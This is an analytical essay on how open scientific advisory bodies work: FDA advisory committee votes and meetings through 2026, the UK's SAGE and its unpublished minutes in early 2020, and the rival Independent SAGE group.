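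Anyone could compare the committee's vote with the FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, but only internal papers could explain how the briefing document was produced. Holding the meeting in public did not ensure that members received an independent account of the evidence. They were still unconvinced, but their vote did not keep the drug off the market. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later limited its coverage of the drug, which effectively doomed it commercially, according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022). Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

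### Whether committees should vote

The aducanumab affair led the FDA to reconsider how it used its committees. Robert Califf, then the commissioner, said in 2023 that he wanted more meetings "but less voting, because people get all worked up about the voting". *What we heard at FDA's listening session on Advisory Committee processes* (DiAngelo, 2024) quotes him explaining that the agency wants to know why someone might vote one way or the other, because the experts may know things that its staff do not. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that Califf also complained of "gladiator votes", meaning votes that reduce a meeting to a yes or no on one question. In *Remarks by Dr. Califf and Dr. Bumpus at the FDA Public Meeting* (Califf and Bumpus, 2024), he added that disagreement between staff and advisers is not always bad, since an agency that always agreed with its advisers would not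 need them.

A vote also gives people with a stake in the result a reason to try to influence it. According to BioCentury's commentary *FDA's advisory committee plans are disappointing*, companies that can afford it spend $1 million or more preparing for a meeting, and members cannot tell whether a company recruited or coached the patients who testify. Investors follow the results too, and the investment bank Jefferies tallies them for its clients. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found no link between the FDA's departures from committee advice and public testimony, members' conflicts of interest or media coverage. That is mildly reassuring about the agency, but they did not test whether such pressure had already affected the votes. Abolishing the vote would not remove the pressure, because companies would still want to influence a discussion the FDA was listening to.

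Some of Califf's senior officials disagreed with him. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that a vote makes members explain their yes or no. Richard Pazdur, the head of the agency's cancer center, said that companies "hear what they want to hear" when they meet reviewers, whereas a vote is clear. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports both remarks. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen argued in *Optimizing the Food and Drug Administration's Use of and Processes for Advisory Committees* (Steinbrook, 2024) that without a vote, either the agency or the companies could more easily "spin the discussion" and disregard the advice. He thought a vote makes the FDA more likely to explain publicly why it decided against the advice. This seems right, because a transcript of several hundred pages will contain remarks to support almost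 any summary, but nobody can describe a vote of ten to one against a drug as support for it.

Members of the FDA's cancer drug committee seldom reported difficulty with yes-or-no votes, which suggests that the format did not badly distort their views. For *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read the committee's transcripts from 2008 to 2022. Members explained 990 of their 1,021 votes, and only 92 of the explanations (9.3%) showed any difficulty in choosing. One member said the decision was "51-49 in my head". Members were about 15 percentage points more likely to report difficulty when the FDA asked whether to keep or withdraw an approved use than when it asked whether to approve a drug.

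The true share of hard choices may be higher, since members who have just voted in public may not want to admit doubt. Part of Califf's complaint was also about how the public interprets a vote, which cannot be judged from the transcripts. Still, the transcripts give little reason to think that voting forces most members to misstate their views, and they show that a committee can provide both a vote count and the members' reasons.

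In a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that RAPS summarizes, Daval and colleagues proposed reforms that keep the vote. They asked the FDA to publish its criteria for convening a committee, release the questions in advance, standardize some of them, and commit to explaining itself whenever it rejects the advice. Public-interest and industry groups also told the agency to keep voting and explain its departures, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees*. Such explanations would do more to correct the impression that committees make the decisions than holding fewer votes would. But BioCentury, in a commentary, criticized Califf and two colleagues for setting out both views on voting in their 2024 article on reform without choosing between them.

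### Fewer meetings in 2025

The next administration questioned the meetings themselves. The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, and meetings on drugs fell by 72% (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In April 2025 the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings. A hiring freeze then kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with relevant expertise for a cancer drug meeting in May, which an agency insider described to BioSpace as "absolute chaos".

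That September, George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's top drug regulator, said that the agency wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. The FDA had just begun publishing the "complete response letters" in which it tells companies why it will not approve their products. Tidmarsh thought the main use of the meetings was to let the public see how the agency worked, and he told KFF Health News that they were "redundant when you have the complete review letters" (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*).

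Outside researchers and former officials welcomed the letters but did not accept them as a substitute for committee discussion. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a Public Citizen publication, argued in December 2025 that the letters reflect the FDA's thinking, whereas a committee's discussion reflects that of outside experts and reaches the agency before it decides. The FDA also writes these letters only when it turns a product down, so they could not have exposed the dispute over aducanumab, which it approved.

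Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, preferred to invite "expert panels" on subjects that interested him. These events are public but lack most of what makes an advisory committee useful to outsiders. The National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* describes them as two-hour events at which 8 to 12 people chosen by the FDA each speak for a few minutes. The FDA has given the public no written evidence for them, and the audience can watch but not comment. Lawrence adds that it is unclear how the agency picks the speakers or checks their conflicts of interest, and that many panels have consisted of people with similar views.

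The administration's objections to the committees had some basis. Officials called them slow and costly, and said that some members had conflicts of interest or came unprepared. But the official who made several of these points in March 2026 spoke anonymously, at a private press briefing held to criticize an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. Some companies wanted the meetings. Sydnexis, which makes an eye treatment, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for one before the FDA canceled it and then rejected the product.

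The FDA went against three of the seven committee recommendations that Jefferies counted in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024 (McKenzie, 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven cases are too few to establish that the rate changed, because at the earlier rate three or more departures would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

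### The return of meetings in 2026

The FDA resumed committee meetings on individual drugs on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap, to consider two AstraZeneca cancer drugs. A consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* thought it was too early to call this a lasting change. Makary left in May, and several more meetings followed that summer. In June a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

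Two votes in July show how a committee can support or challenge the agency. The FDA had cancelled a 2025 meeting on Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and then rejected the product. When a committee finally considered the therapy, its members also concluded that the company had not proved its benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). A day later, another committee supported a Replimune melanoma drug that the FDA had rejected twice and its scientists still doubted (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

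The White House now has to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to handle, three officials told Lawrence. In July 2026, a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Wider use of peptides is a cause associated with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the vote, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports. A public vote lets outsiders hold the agency to its experts' advice, but this is much less useful if officials choose experts for the advice they expect them to give.

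In September 2026 the FDA began a nationwide search for new committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its transparent regulatory process. A year earlier, its top drug regulator had wanted to stop holding most of their meetings on individual drugs.

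## SAGE in early 2020 and its unpublished minutes

FDA committee members debate in public and vote by name, but in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic SAGE, Britain's scientific advisory group for emergencies, gave ministers agreed statements that the public could not read. Ministers still relied on its authority in public. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the report by UK Covid-19 Inquiry chair Heather Hallett on how the UK's governments made their decisions.

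### From discussion to consensus statement

SAGE has no fixed members. The government activates it for an emergency, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser chairs it. It supplies scientific advice to COBR, the emergency committee of ministers and senior officials. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser in 2020, called a first "precautionary" meeting on 22 January. He and his co-chair, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chose the first experts in consultation with SAGE's secretariat. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021), this was the ninth time since 2009 that the government had activated SAGE. Earlier emergencies had usually been short, but this time SAGE met 105 times in just over two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

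At each meeting the participants, government advisers and outside scientists, debated the evidence. Observers from government departments listened, reported back, and spoke only to ask a question or clarify a point.

Specialist groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M, which had at least 40 members, modeled the epidemic. SPI-B advised on behavior, and NERVTAG, an existing health department committee, assessed the threat from new respiratory viruses. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London told the Commons committee that SPI-M's modeling teams would take a question away, work on it independently, and return two or three days later with their best estimates. The group then compared the results and agreed on a statement for SAGE. The modelers settled on an estimate before they heard their colleagues' answers, which the FDA does not ask of its committee members. Working independently is a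 good defense against conformity, but it does not help when all the teams use the same faulty data.

After each SAGE meeting the secretariat wrote minutes, Vallance and Whitty signed them off, and officials sent them around government. These minutes were SAGE's formal advice, and they took the form of a consensus statement because a 2010 review of the response to swine flu had asked for "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Whitty told MPs it was not very useful to say to ministers, "There are 16 opinions. Here are all 16. Make up your mind." Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, thought that a prime minister who heard conflicting opinions would ask Whitty and Vallance which one to believe, and end up relying on one person's view. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, the modeling group's emergency arm, estimated that reaching a consensus added at most two days.

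The minutes named the participants but presented their views as those of SAGE, or as what "the science suggests". Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally rated how confident the group was.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, believed that this gave ministers too few options and might have given an impression of groupthink. Whitty accepted that it was a potential weakness, but said that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that the observers heard the whole debate. The briefings helped only people who attended them or saw a record, and Hallett found it unclear whether observers felt able to challenge the minutes. So even inside government, someone who had only the minutes could not tell a unanimous view from a majority one.

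### January to June 2020

SAGE guidance from 2012 called on the government to publish the evidence behind its decisions, though "often" only after the emergency. In practice, the government had always waited until the emergency was over. SAGE met about COVID-19 until February 2022, so the same practice would have kept the minutes of January 2020 secret for two years. The Cabinet Office decided whether to publish. The minutes of the *Eighteenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020), held on 23 March, carried an instruction not to share them beyond the government and SAGE's participants.

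The government also concealed names, including some that had been public. A government website listed the members of SPI-M in July 2019, but the list was gone by 24 March 2020.

The first evidence papers came out on 20 March. Four days earlier, Ferguson's team at Imperial had produced a modeling report that, according to the press, persuaded the government to change its strategy. The government listed it as the only modeling of interventions that SAGE had received, and outside scientists could not tell what else the group had considered. On 23 March Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a national lockdown. A second batch of papers followed a week later.

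Meanwhile, the Commons committee had asked Vallance who the advisers were. He replied on 4 April that he was withholding the names on the advice of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, to keep members safe and shield them from lobbying. Later that month Whitty told the committee that the advice reflected SAGE's role in security emergencies, and that the pandemic was not one. He said that neither he nor Vallance objected in principle to publishing the names.

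In late April the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. This raised the possibility that a political adviser had influenced advice that ministers were presenting as independent science. Without an attendance list, outsiders could not tell how often he had attended.

The government published the participants' names on 4 May, leaving out any who objected. It released a larger set of papers the next day and the minutes of every meeting so far on 29 May. From then on it routinely published minutes and papers within two weeks, except papers relating to policies still under consideration or national security. By 29 May, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up Independent SAGE, a rival group that promised to work openly.

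The released minutes did not settle which political advisers had attended. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the published record of the 13 March meeting, includes a warning that its list of attendees may be incomplete because nobody had consistently recorded observers and officials. In January 2021 the Commons committee was still asking the government to name those advisers.

Vallance had pressed for publication from inside government. In July 2020 he told a House of Lords committee that "we definitely made a mistake" by not releasing the minutes and papers quickly, according to *Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty say advisory group should have published minutes* in Research Professional News.

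### How fast cases were doubling

In March 2020 SAGE underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. This error, which appears in its minutes, makes it possible to test whether secrecy harmed the advice. Modelers often measure growth by the doubling time, the number of days an epidemic takes to double in size. While growth is steady, infections, hospital admissions and deaths all have the same doubling time, although admissions and deaths lag behind infections.

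SAGE's minutes of 18 March gave a doubling time of five to seven days, according to HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*. Two days later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) gave three to five days for cases in intensive care. SAGE had accepted a similar figure by 23 March, when *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) recorded a doubling time of three to four days for intensive care patients.

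The difference between a six-day and a three-day doubling time changed how long the country had to prepare. HuffPost illustrated this by comparing the UK, which reported 10 daily deaths on 14 March, with Italy, which reported 285, or 28.5 times as many. The UK would need log₂(28.5), or about 4.8, doublings to reach Italy's level. At a six-day doubling time, that would take just over four weeks, which explains the government's claim that the UK was about four weeks behind Italy. At a three-day doubling time, it would take about two weeks.

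| | Doubling every six days | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| Time for UK daily deaths to reach Italy's level of 14 March | 29 days | 14.5 days |
| Growth in the nine days before restrictions have a measurable effect | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Time gained by doubling hospital capacity | 6 days | 3 days |
| Current cases compared with six-day-old figures | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |

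The nine-day figure for the delay comes from the modelers who calculated the shorter doubling time. *Making pandemics big* (Rhodes and Lancaster, 2022) traces how the estimate changed, using interviews with 29 scientists involved in the UK's response. The modelers combined European figures for confirmed cases, deaths, and hospital and intensive care admissions, and found that the epidemic was doubling about every three days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) published the work in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, concluding that even doubling the number of hospital beds would not gain enough time and that "the storm has already arrived".

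SAGE had some warning that its figures were unreliable. On 2 March its modelers, SPI-M-O (2020), had written that accurate estimates would take weeks, not days, once the virus was spreading widely. An early planning table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) assumed a doubling time of 4.6 days, already shorter than the figure in the 18 March minutes. On 13 March SAGE learned that its modelers' data were five to seven days old. According to *SAGE 15 minutes*, it concluded that there were more cases than it had thought and that the UK might be further along the epidemic curve, but it still expected broadly the same trajectory and the same time to the peak. SAGE therefore corrected its estimate of the epidemic's size a week before its modelers corrected the estimate of its speed.

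### Could outsiders have corrected it sooner?

Outside scientists could probably have estimated the doubling time, since countries were reporting cases and deaths every day. But they could not see which figure SAGE was using, so they could dispute the public claim about Italy but had to guess at the assumption behind it. Research Professional News' *Kit Yates says 'some opinions or estimates that might have been valid didn't get heard'* reports the complaint of a mathematician outside SAGE. The health department replied that it had only limited data in early March and that its estimates changed as the science did.

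When outsiders got SAGE's material, they quickly criticized it. On 25 March, five days after the first papers came out, Richard Horton, the editor of the *Lancet*, told the Commons committee that SAGE's evidence contained a "somewhat pedestrian evaluation" of the threat. He thought SAGE had overlooked three papers on the outbreak in China that his journal had published in January. The same thing happened in the autumn. On 31 October, when Johnson announced a second lockdown, his advisers showed a graph with a scenario of 4,000 deaths a day. The government released the underlying data three days later, and critics objected that the figures were out of date. The statistics regulator wrote to warn Vallance that week about the lack of transparency.

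Timing is the main reason to doubt that publication would have made much difference in March. SAGE's modelers revised the figure from the 18 March meeting within two days. Under the two-week schedule that the government adopted in May, the minutes of that meeting would have appeared around 1 April, more than a week after the lockdown began. Publication would have helped only if the government had released the minutes within a day or so, or had already released earlier papers that used the same assumption. Releasing earlier papers was feasible, since SAGE had been meeting since January, and might have brought the correction forward by several days.

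Locking down several days earlier could have saved many lives. Ferguson told MPs in June 2020 that doing so a week earlier would have cut the final death toll by at least half. But a better estimate could have helped only if ministers had acted on it, and other problems contributed to both the poor estimate and the slow decisions.

One of these was the data. The UK was so short of tests that it was testing only people ill enough to be in hospital, and the national infection survey did not begin until May. *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (Jit, Jombart and colleagues, 2020) later used critical care admissions to estimate that there were 114,000 new cases on 23 March. Working more openly would not have let SAGE's modelers see most of those infections.

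SAGE also drew on a narrow group of experts. Leon Danon, a modeler on SPI-M-O, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that teams from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and that this made its advice less robust. Vallance admitted a tendency to invite experts who were already "known". Other scientists told the Commons committee that SAGE had made too little use of specialists in public health, immunology and coronaviruses. Secrecy itself probably did some harm here, because people cannot easily complain that a panel lacks a coronavirus specialist when they do not know who is on it.

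Another problem was that SAGE's scientists did not know what ministers would accept. John Edmunds, a modeler on SPI-M, said that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because "it was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Vallance and Whitty were careful not to tell SAGE what ministers had discussed, which protected its independence but left members unsure what the government wanted. Publishing SAGE's minutes would not have solved this, because members lacked information about the government's aims.

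Ministers also had difficulty with the advice. Researchers from Liverpool and Oxford who interviewed the government's scientific advisers told the Commons committee of heated exchanges in mid-March, in which advisers said the government was "not moving fast enough". In July 2020, four months after the doubling time became so important, Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Secrecy may have delayed the correction by a few days, but poor data and slow decisions seem to have done more damage.

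### The case for confidentiality

Vallance told the inquiry that SAGE had kept its minutes private because of established practice, for security, and so that ministers could consider their options in confidence. Whitty added that many papers were at an early stage and had not been peer reviewed. The secretariat was also under "huge pressure" and needed the scientists' permission to publish work in their names.

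The practical problems justify a delay of days or weeks. Peer review is a weaker excuse, since the government was basing decisions on the unfinished work and could have benefited from outside criticism. Events in autumn 2020 lend some support to Whitty's caution. The modelers' worst-case scenarios described the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, but the government used them to justify the second lockdown. Newspapers and politicians then treated them as failed predictions and attacked the modelers. The government could have reduced the risk of this by explaining the scenarios clearly when it presented them.

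The danger to named scientists was more serious. In June 2021 two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed police protection for nine months. Someone threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family, and the police asked them to leave home for a few days. Photographers waited outside some advisers' houses, and some coverage included enough detail to identify a home address. Julia Gog, a Cambridge mathematician on SAGE, received abuse from people who regarded scientists as "fair game". Devi Sridhar, who sat on Scotland's equivalent group and received death threats, told the inquiry that she did not know whether she would serve again.

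Whitty argued that if naming advisers endangers them or their families, or keeps the best scientists from advising, the harm may outweigh the benefits of transparency. He still thought that advice should be published by default. This distinction is sensible, because the public can check a model without knowing who spoke for it in a meeting. But concealing SAGE's membership would have done little to protect Whitty or Van-Tam, who were already well known from their public posts. It would have done more to protect academics like Gog, but it would also have hidden the group's narrow range of expertise and any conflicts of interest. Hallett thought that ministers' talk of following the science might also have contributed to the abuse, by suggesting that scientists had dictated the restrictions.

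There is little evidence on whether SAGE's discussions became more guarded after publication began. Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that the experts had advised "freely and frankly", but he was describing the whole pandemic up to then, most of which came before the minutes were public. Comparing earlier and later minutes would not help much, because both leave out most of the disagreement. Meetings also grew from fewer than 20 named participants to often more than 30, which could itself have changed the discussion. Hallett heard that most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication, so they do not seem to have wanted the secrecy that was meant to protect their candor. They also had less to fear than an FDA committee member, since the minutes did not show who had said what.

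### The inquiries and the government's response

In January 2021 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the lack of transparency had hampered public understanding and scrutiny in the early weeks. It found that the security advice had not justified withholding the participants' names for more than three months. It was satisfied that SAGE had responded in time, but noted concerns that ministers had acted on the evidence too slowly. The committee also complained that the government was repeating the mistake. The new Joint Biosecurity Centre, which monitored outbreaks, had begun work without full transparency, and the government had not published the advice it received on the economic and social effects of restrictions.

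The Covid-19 Inquiry's report of November 2025 agreed that SAGE should have published from the start. Hallett recommended that in future emergencies the UK's governments publish expert groups' minutes and technical advice, including economic advice, as soon as possible. She allowed exceptions for reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality. An earlier submission defending SAGE (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024) argued that nobody could really object to full publication once people understood that scientists advise and ministers decide.

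Hallett was more favorable to the consensus method. She thought it had, on balance, strengthened the advice, and that recording every variation of opinion would have taken too long. But she wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was, highlight any uncertainties and explain their causes. To guard against groupthink, she called for a wider range of experts, including dissenters, and for a register that scientists could apply to join.

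These changes to the minutes matter as much as prompt publication. A scientist who read the minutes of 18 March could have objected to the doubling time of five to seven days, but a consensus statement would not have shown whether anyone at the meeting had already objected. A note that the group had low confidence in the figure would have warned both ministers and outsiders without identifying anyone.

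In its March 2026 response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) promised to refresh its register of experts that year and to review the support it gives SAGE's participants by 2027. It was more cautious about publishing advice. In its 2024 guidance, it had promised to publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", and in the response it added that officials would try to do so as soon as practicable. But the response leaves the government of the day to weigh the risks of disclosure against factors that include the maturity of the advice and "public opinion". Hallett's exceptions covered specific harms, such as a threat to someone's safety. A government that can also consider public opinion could withhold advice because it expects the public to dislike it.

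## Independent SAGE and the effect of openness on public trust

In May 2020, while the British government was still keeping SAGE's minutes private, David King set up Independent SAGE, a rival group that promised to advise in public. King had been the government's chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007. The new group had no official standing, and its members were unpaid. For nearly two years, until the government stood SAGE down in spring 2022, Britain had two panels advising on the same epidemic, with some scientists sitting on both. The panels also disagreed about what advisers are for, so openness cannot explain all the differences between them.

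### How the group worked

King objected that ministers could say they were following scientific advice when nobody outside could check. He told Research Professional News that scientific advice has to be transparent because science depends on peer review. CRASSH's *Independent SAGE and their continued quest for transparency* reports that he also warned that secrecy could make the public lose trust in the science. In an interview with *Science*, he said that SAGE should publish its membership and advice but that not every advisory meeting had to be open to the public, so he was not asking SAGE to work like an FDA committee.

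Independent SAGE started with a public meeting on 4 May 2020, when 13 experts discussed the government's strategy for two and a half hours on a YouTube livestream and others contributed through Twitter. The government released the names of most SAGE participants the same day. Clarke (2021) reports in *Covid-19's rebel scientists* that Deenan Pillay, a virologist who later chaired Independent SAGE, would not claim that the group had influenced the timing of the release.

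The group began weekly briefings in late June, just after the government stopped its daily press conferences. A member presented the latest figures, often followed by a guest or a new report, and the panel then took questions from journalists and the public. The group also sometimes consulted on its reports. It published a draft on schools on 22 May, discussed it online with parents and teachers, and six days later issued a revised version with a risk assessment tool and answers to their questions.

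Members did most of their deliberating in private, in a 90-minute online meeting every Thursday evening and by e-mail and WhatsApp. In these discussions they reviewed new evidence, chose report subjects by consensus and decided what to recommend. The Friday audience saw members explain and defend their advice, but seldom saw them work it out. Independent SAGE answered to the public far more than SAGE did, but its internal arguments were about as private.

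### Reopening schools

The government planned to start reopening schools in England on 1 June 2020. Independent SAGE's *When Should a School Reopen?* (2020), published four days earlier, concluded that this was not safe everywhere.

SAGE had considered the same question and interpreted the evidence in much the same way. *SAGE 31 minutes* (2020), the record of its 1 May meeting, reports high confidence that children become less seriously ill than adults, but low confidence that younger children are less likely to catch the virus. SAGE ranked reopening nurseries as the safest option and reopening secondary schools as the riskiest. It expected changes in behavior outside schools, such as parents returning to work, to matter more than the schools themselves. By 21 May it estimated that R, the average number of people each infected person infects, was between 0.7 and 1.0. *SAGE 38 minutes* (2020)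 warns that this left "little headroom" without contact tracing. Independent SAGE also wanted a working local test and trace system.

SAGE described these risks but did not recommend a date for reopening schools. Independent SAGE set conditions for reopening and said that most of the country had not yet met them, although some rural areas might be ready early. To reach that conclusion, it had to judge how much infection was worth accepting for a few more weeks of school, a judgment that SAGE left to ministers.

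Independent SAGE nevertheless accused the government of ignoring SAGE's advice. Its report noted that all seven reopening plans SAGE had modeled risked pushing R above 1, and that the government had chosen a plan SAGE had not modeled. Its press release, *Government failing to follow advice of own SAGE group in opening schools*, went further, saying that R "will rise above 1". SAGE had been more cautious in the minutes of its 21 May meeting, which called its comparison of the plans illustrative, warned against using it for predictions, and said that the more modest plans carried less risk. The government did not publish the minutes until 19 June, so the public argument over SAGE's advice took place without them.

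Independent SAGE also published estimates of the daily risk to a child under ten in a class of 15:

| Chance on a given day | 1 June | 15 June | 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a contagious classmate at school | 4.21% | 2.09% | 0.49% |
| Catching the virus if at school | 1.46% | 0.72% | 0.15% |
| Catching the virus if at home | 0.61% | 0.30% | 0.06% |

Anyone can check these figures, and the infection risks look much too high. The official infection survey SAGE was using found about 0.11 new infections per 100 people a week, or about 0.016% of people a day. A risk of 0.61% a day for a child at home is nearly 40 times that rate. It is also about six times the highest modeling estimate SAGE mentioned, which was 60,000 infections a day, or roughly 0.1% of the population. The survey covered all ages, not just children, but Independent SAGE thought children were as likely as adults to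 be infected.

The report's main argument for delay was that waiting two weeks would halve the risk. That depends on how fast the epidemic was shrinking, though not on the absolute figures. If each round of infections takes five days, two weeks contain 2.8 rounds, and infections halve only if R is about 0.78. With R at 0.95, still within SAGE's range, the same delay would cut the risk by only 13%. The report did say that the risk of death was extremely small on any of the dates.

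### Suppressing the virus

The two groups differed more over the aim of policy. In June 2020 Independent SAGE backed "zero Covid", the approach taken by countries such as New Zealand, which tried to suppress the virus and eventually eliminate it. SAGE agreed that fewer infections would be better. With low numbers, contact tracers could keep up, fewer people would have to isolate, and officials would have longer to notice a new rise. But SAGE said that choosing a target level was an operational decision and "not for SAGE".

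Michie, West and colleagues argue in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) that this restraint was less neutral than it looked. They say that SAGE participants had argued firmly early in the pandemic for "flattening the curve" instead of elimination, and that SAGE's experts could address only the questions the government put to them. Susan Michie and Robert West both belonged to Independent SAGE or its behavioral group, so they were hardly impartial, but they have a point. A panel that studies only the policies ministers might accept has tacitly adopted the ministers' goals, and John Edmunds's account of why SAGE's modelers were slow to study lockdowns fits that description.

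This doesn't mean scientists should choose the goal. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told Clarke that expertise can help estimate a policy's harms and benefits, but that weighing them is a political decision unless the answer is "barn-door obvious". Pillay held much the same view before the pandemic but changed his mind during it. Independent SAGE did at least state its goal, so readers who thought elimination unrealistic or too costly could take that goal into account when reading its advice.

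SAGE and Independent SAGE often gave similar advice. Christina Pagel, a mathematician in Independent SAGE, said in October 2020 that the two groups diverged only very rarely. Independent SAGE called for new restrictions that month, but it backed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown only after SAGE had.

### Dissent and other criticisms

The most damaging criticism came from Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health and founding member, who thought the group was recommending measures before it had fully considered the uncertainties and possible harms. In summer 2020 she declined to endorse its reports on face masks and mass testing, and asked to add a note to each explaining why. Other members objected. In e-mails that Clarke obtained, Pillay called the group "generally similar-minded" and said that minority reports would "significantly reduce our impact". Another member, Gabriel Scally,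 thought the group's influence depended on a unified voice. The group did not renew Pollock's membership that September.

SAGE also left minority opinions out of its minutes, but an outsider might have expected better from Independent SAGE, which was founded on transparency, especially as one of its members, Anthony Costello, had promised in May to bring different viewpoints together. The group replied to Clarke that it understood the need to address uncertainty, but that industries had exploited claims of complexity to block public health measures. That hardly justifies leaving a member's objections out of a report, though it is a reason to explain uncertainty carefully. When members reviewed their first year, they accepted that a close group of like-minded scientists risked groupthink, and said they had tried to counter it by inviting outside academics to briefings and discussions.

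The group's name also drew criticism. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, said that it "almost certainly created confusion", and Gavin Morgan, a psychologist on SPI-B, SAGE's behavioral subgroup, felt that it cast doubt on the official advisers' independence. Channel 4's *New reports consider evidence for reopening schools* had to tell its audience not to confuse the two groups. Independent SAGE's members later acknowledged the risk of confusion but kept the name.

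Critics also questioned how independent the group was. The Citizens, an activist organization founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, helped set it up, streamed its briefings and ran its social media. Cadwalladr wrote in May 2021 that The Citizens had been running several projects "in stealth mode", including Independent SAGE. The Citizens also posted a promotional video with doctored footage suggesting that Johnson, Whitty and Vallance had nothing to say about the pandemic, and removed it after a backlash. Both organizations say that The Citizens had no influence on the scientific advice, and Clarke presents no evidence that it did. But François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, complained that the group had presented itself as a spontaneous movement of concerned academics. If so, its audience did not have the kind of information about interests that FDA committee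 members must disclose.

Others accused the group of alarmism. In July 2021 some members signed a letter in the *Lancet* against lifting the last restrictions in England. The letter highlighted the health secretary's remark that cases could reach 100,000 a day, but they peaked at about 45,000. The group stood by the letter, saying that people had been more careful than the new rules required. If that is true, the warning depended on a guess about how people would behave.

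### Scientists on both panels

In June 2020 several members of SPI-B joined Independent SAGE's new behavioral group. According to e-mails that month between Vallance and James Rubin, who co-chaired SPI-B, they made up eight of the group's nine members. Rubin doubted that the group would bring "a fresh perspective". Vallance warned him that government departments were becoming "very wary" of putting anything to SPI-B because they feared leaks or misuse.

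The two sides had already clashed over secrecy. In May the government had released an SPI-B paper with heavy redactions that hid members' criticisms of policies still under consideration. Some members described the hidden passages to the *Guardian*, and officials told Rubin they would set up a leak inquiry. Rubin, who recounted the episode to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), thought the redactions were heavy-handed, although without them the paper would have had to wait until ministers had decided. Vallance agreed that redactions should be kept to a minimum, and a version with much of the text restored soon followed.

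Rubin told the inquiry that the members who joined Independent SAGE had broken no rules and had every right to do so. But senior officials warned him at least three times that leaks and public criticism of policy could make SPI-B lose the government's trust. A department that expects its advisers to attack its plans on television may stop telling them about those plans. This is the best argument for confidentiality from the British case, because publishing minutes without names would do little to protect the government's candor with its advisers. The evidence is thin, though. Rubin began to say that the members' decision had affected the government's engagement with SPI-B, then corrected himself and said he had been told that it had.

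Rubin also saw that SPI-B benefited from publishing its work, because bloggers wrote about its papers and pointed to data the group might have missed. He never found a way to reconcile the two concerns. He suggested a better induction for a future panel, so that advisers would learn early how public comments could affect their influence, and he opposed anything that might discourage good scientists from serving.

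### Influence and later history

Independent SAGE reached a large audience for a scientific committee. By October 2021 the media had cited it more than 85,000 times, according to Clarke, and each briefing drew up to 1,500 live viewers on YouTube and another 10,000 to 20,000 later. It had less success with the Westminster government, which never publicly considered zero Covid. Pagel said that the politicians who took up its recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power". James Wilsdon, who studies science advice, suggested that the group might still have shifted the national debate by making a stronger case for lockdown than anyone else.

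According to its *About* page, Independent SAGE stopped most of its activity in December 2023, after 62 reports and 139 streamed briefings. It has not formally disbanded, and says it could start again if circumstances changed.

### Openness and trust

King's prediction that secrecy would damage trust is hard to test from the group's history. Many viewers said they had come to trust it, but they had chosen to watch, and some were probably already looking for an alternative to the government's advisers. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see either a more open or a less open message. They can also measure trust in the source separately from acceptance of its advice.

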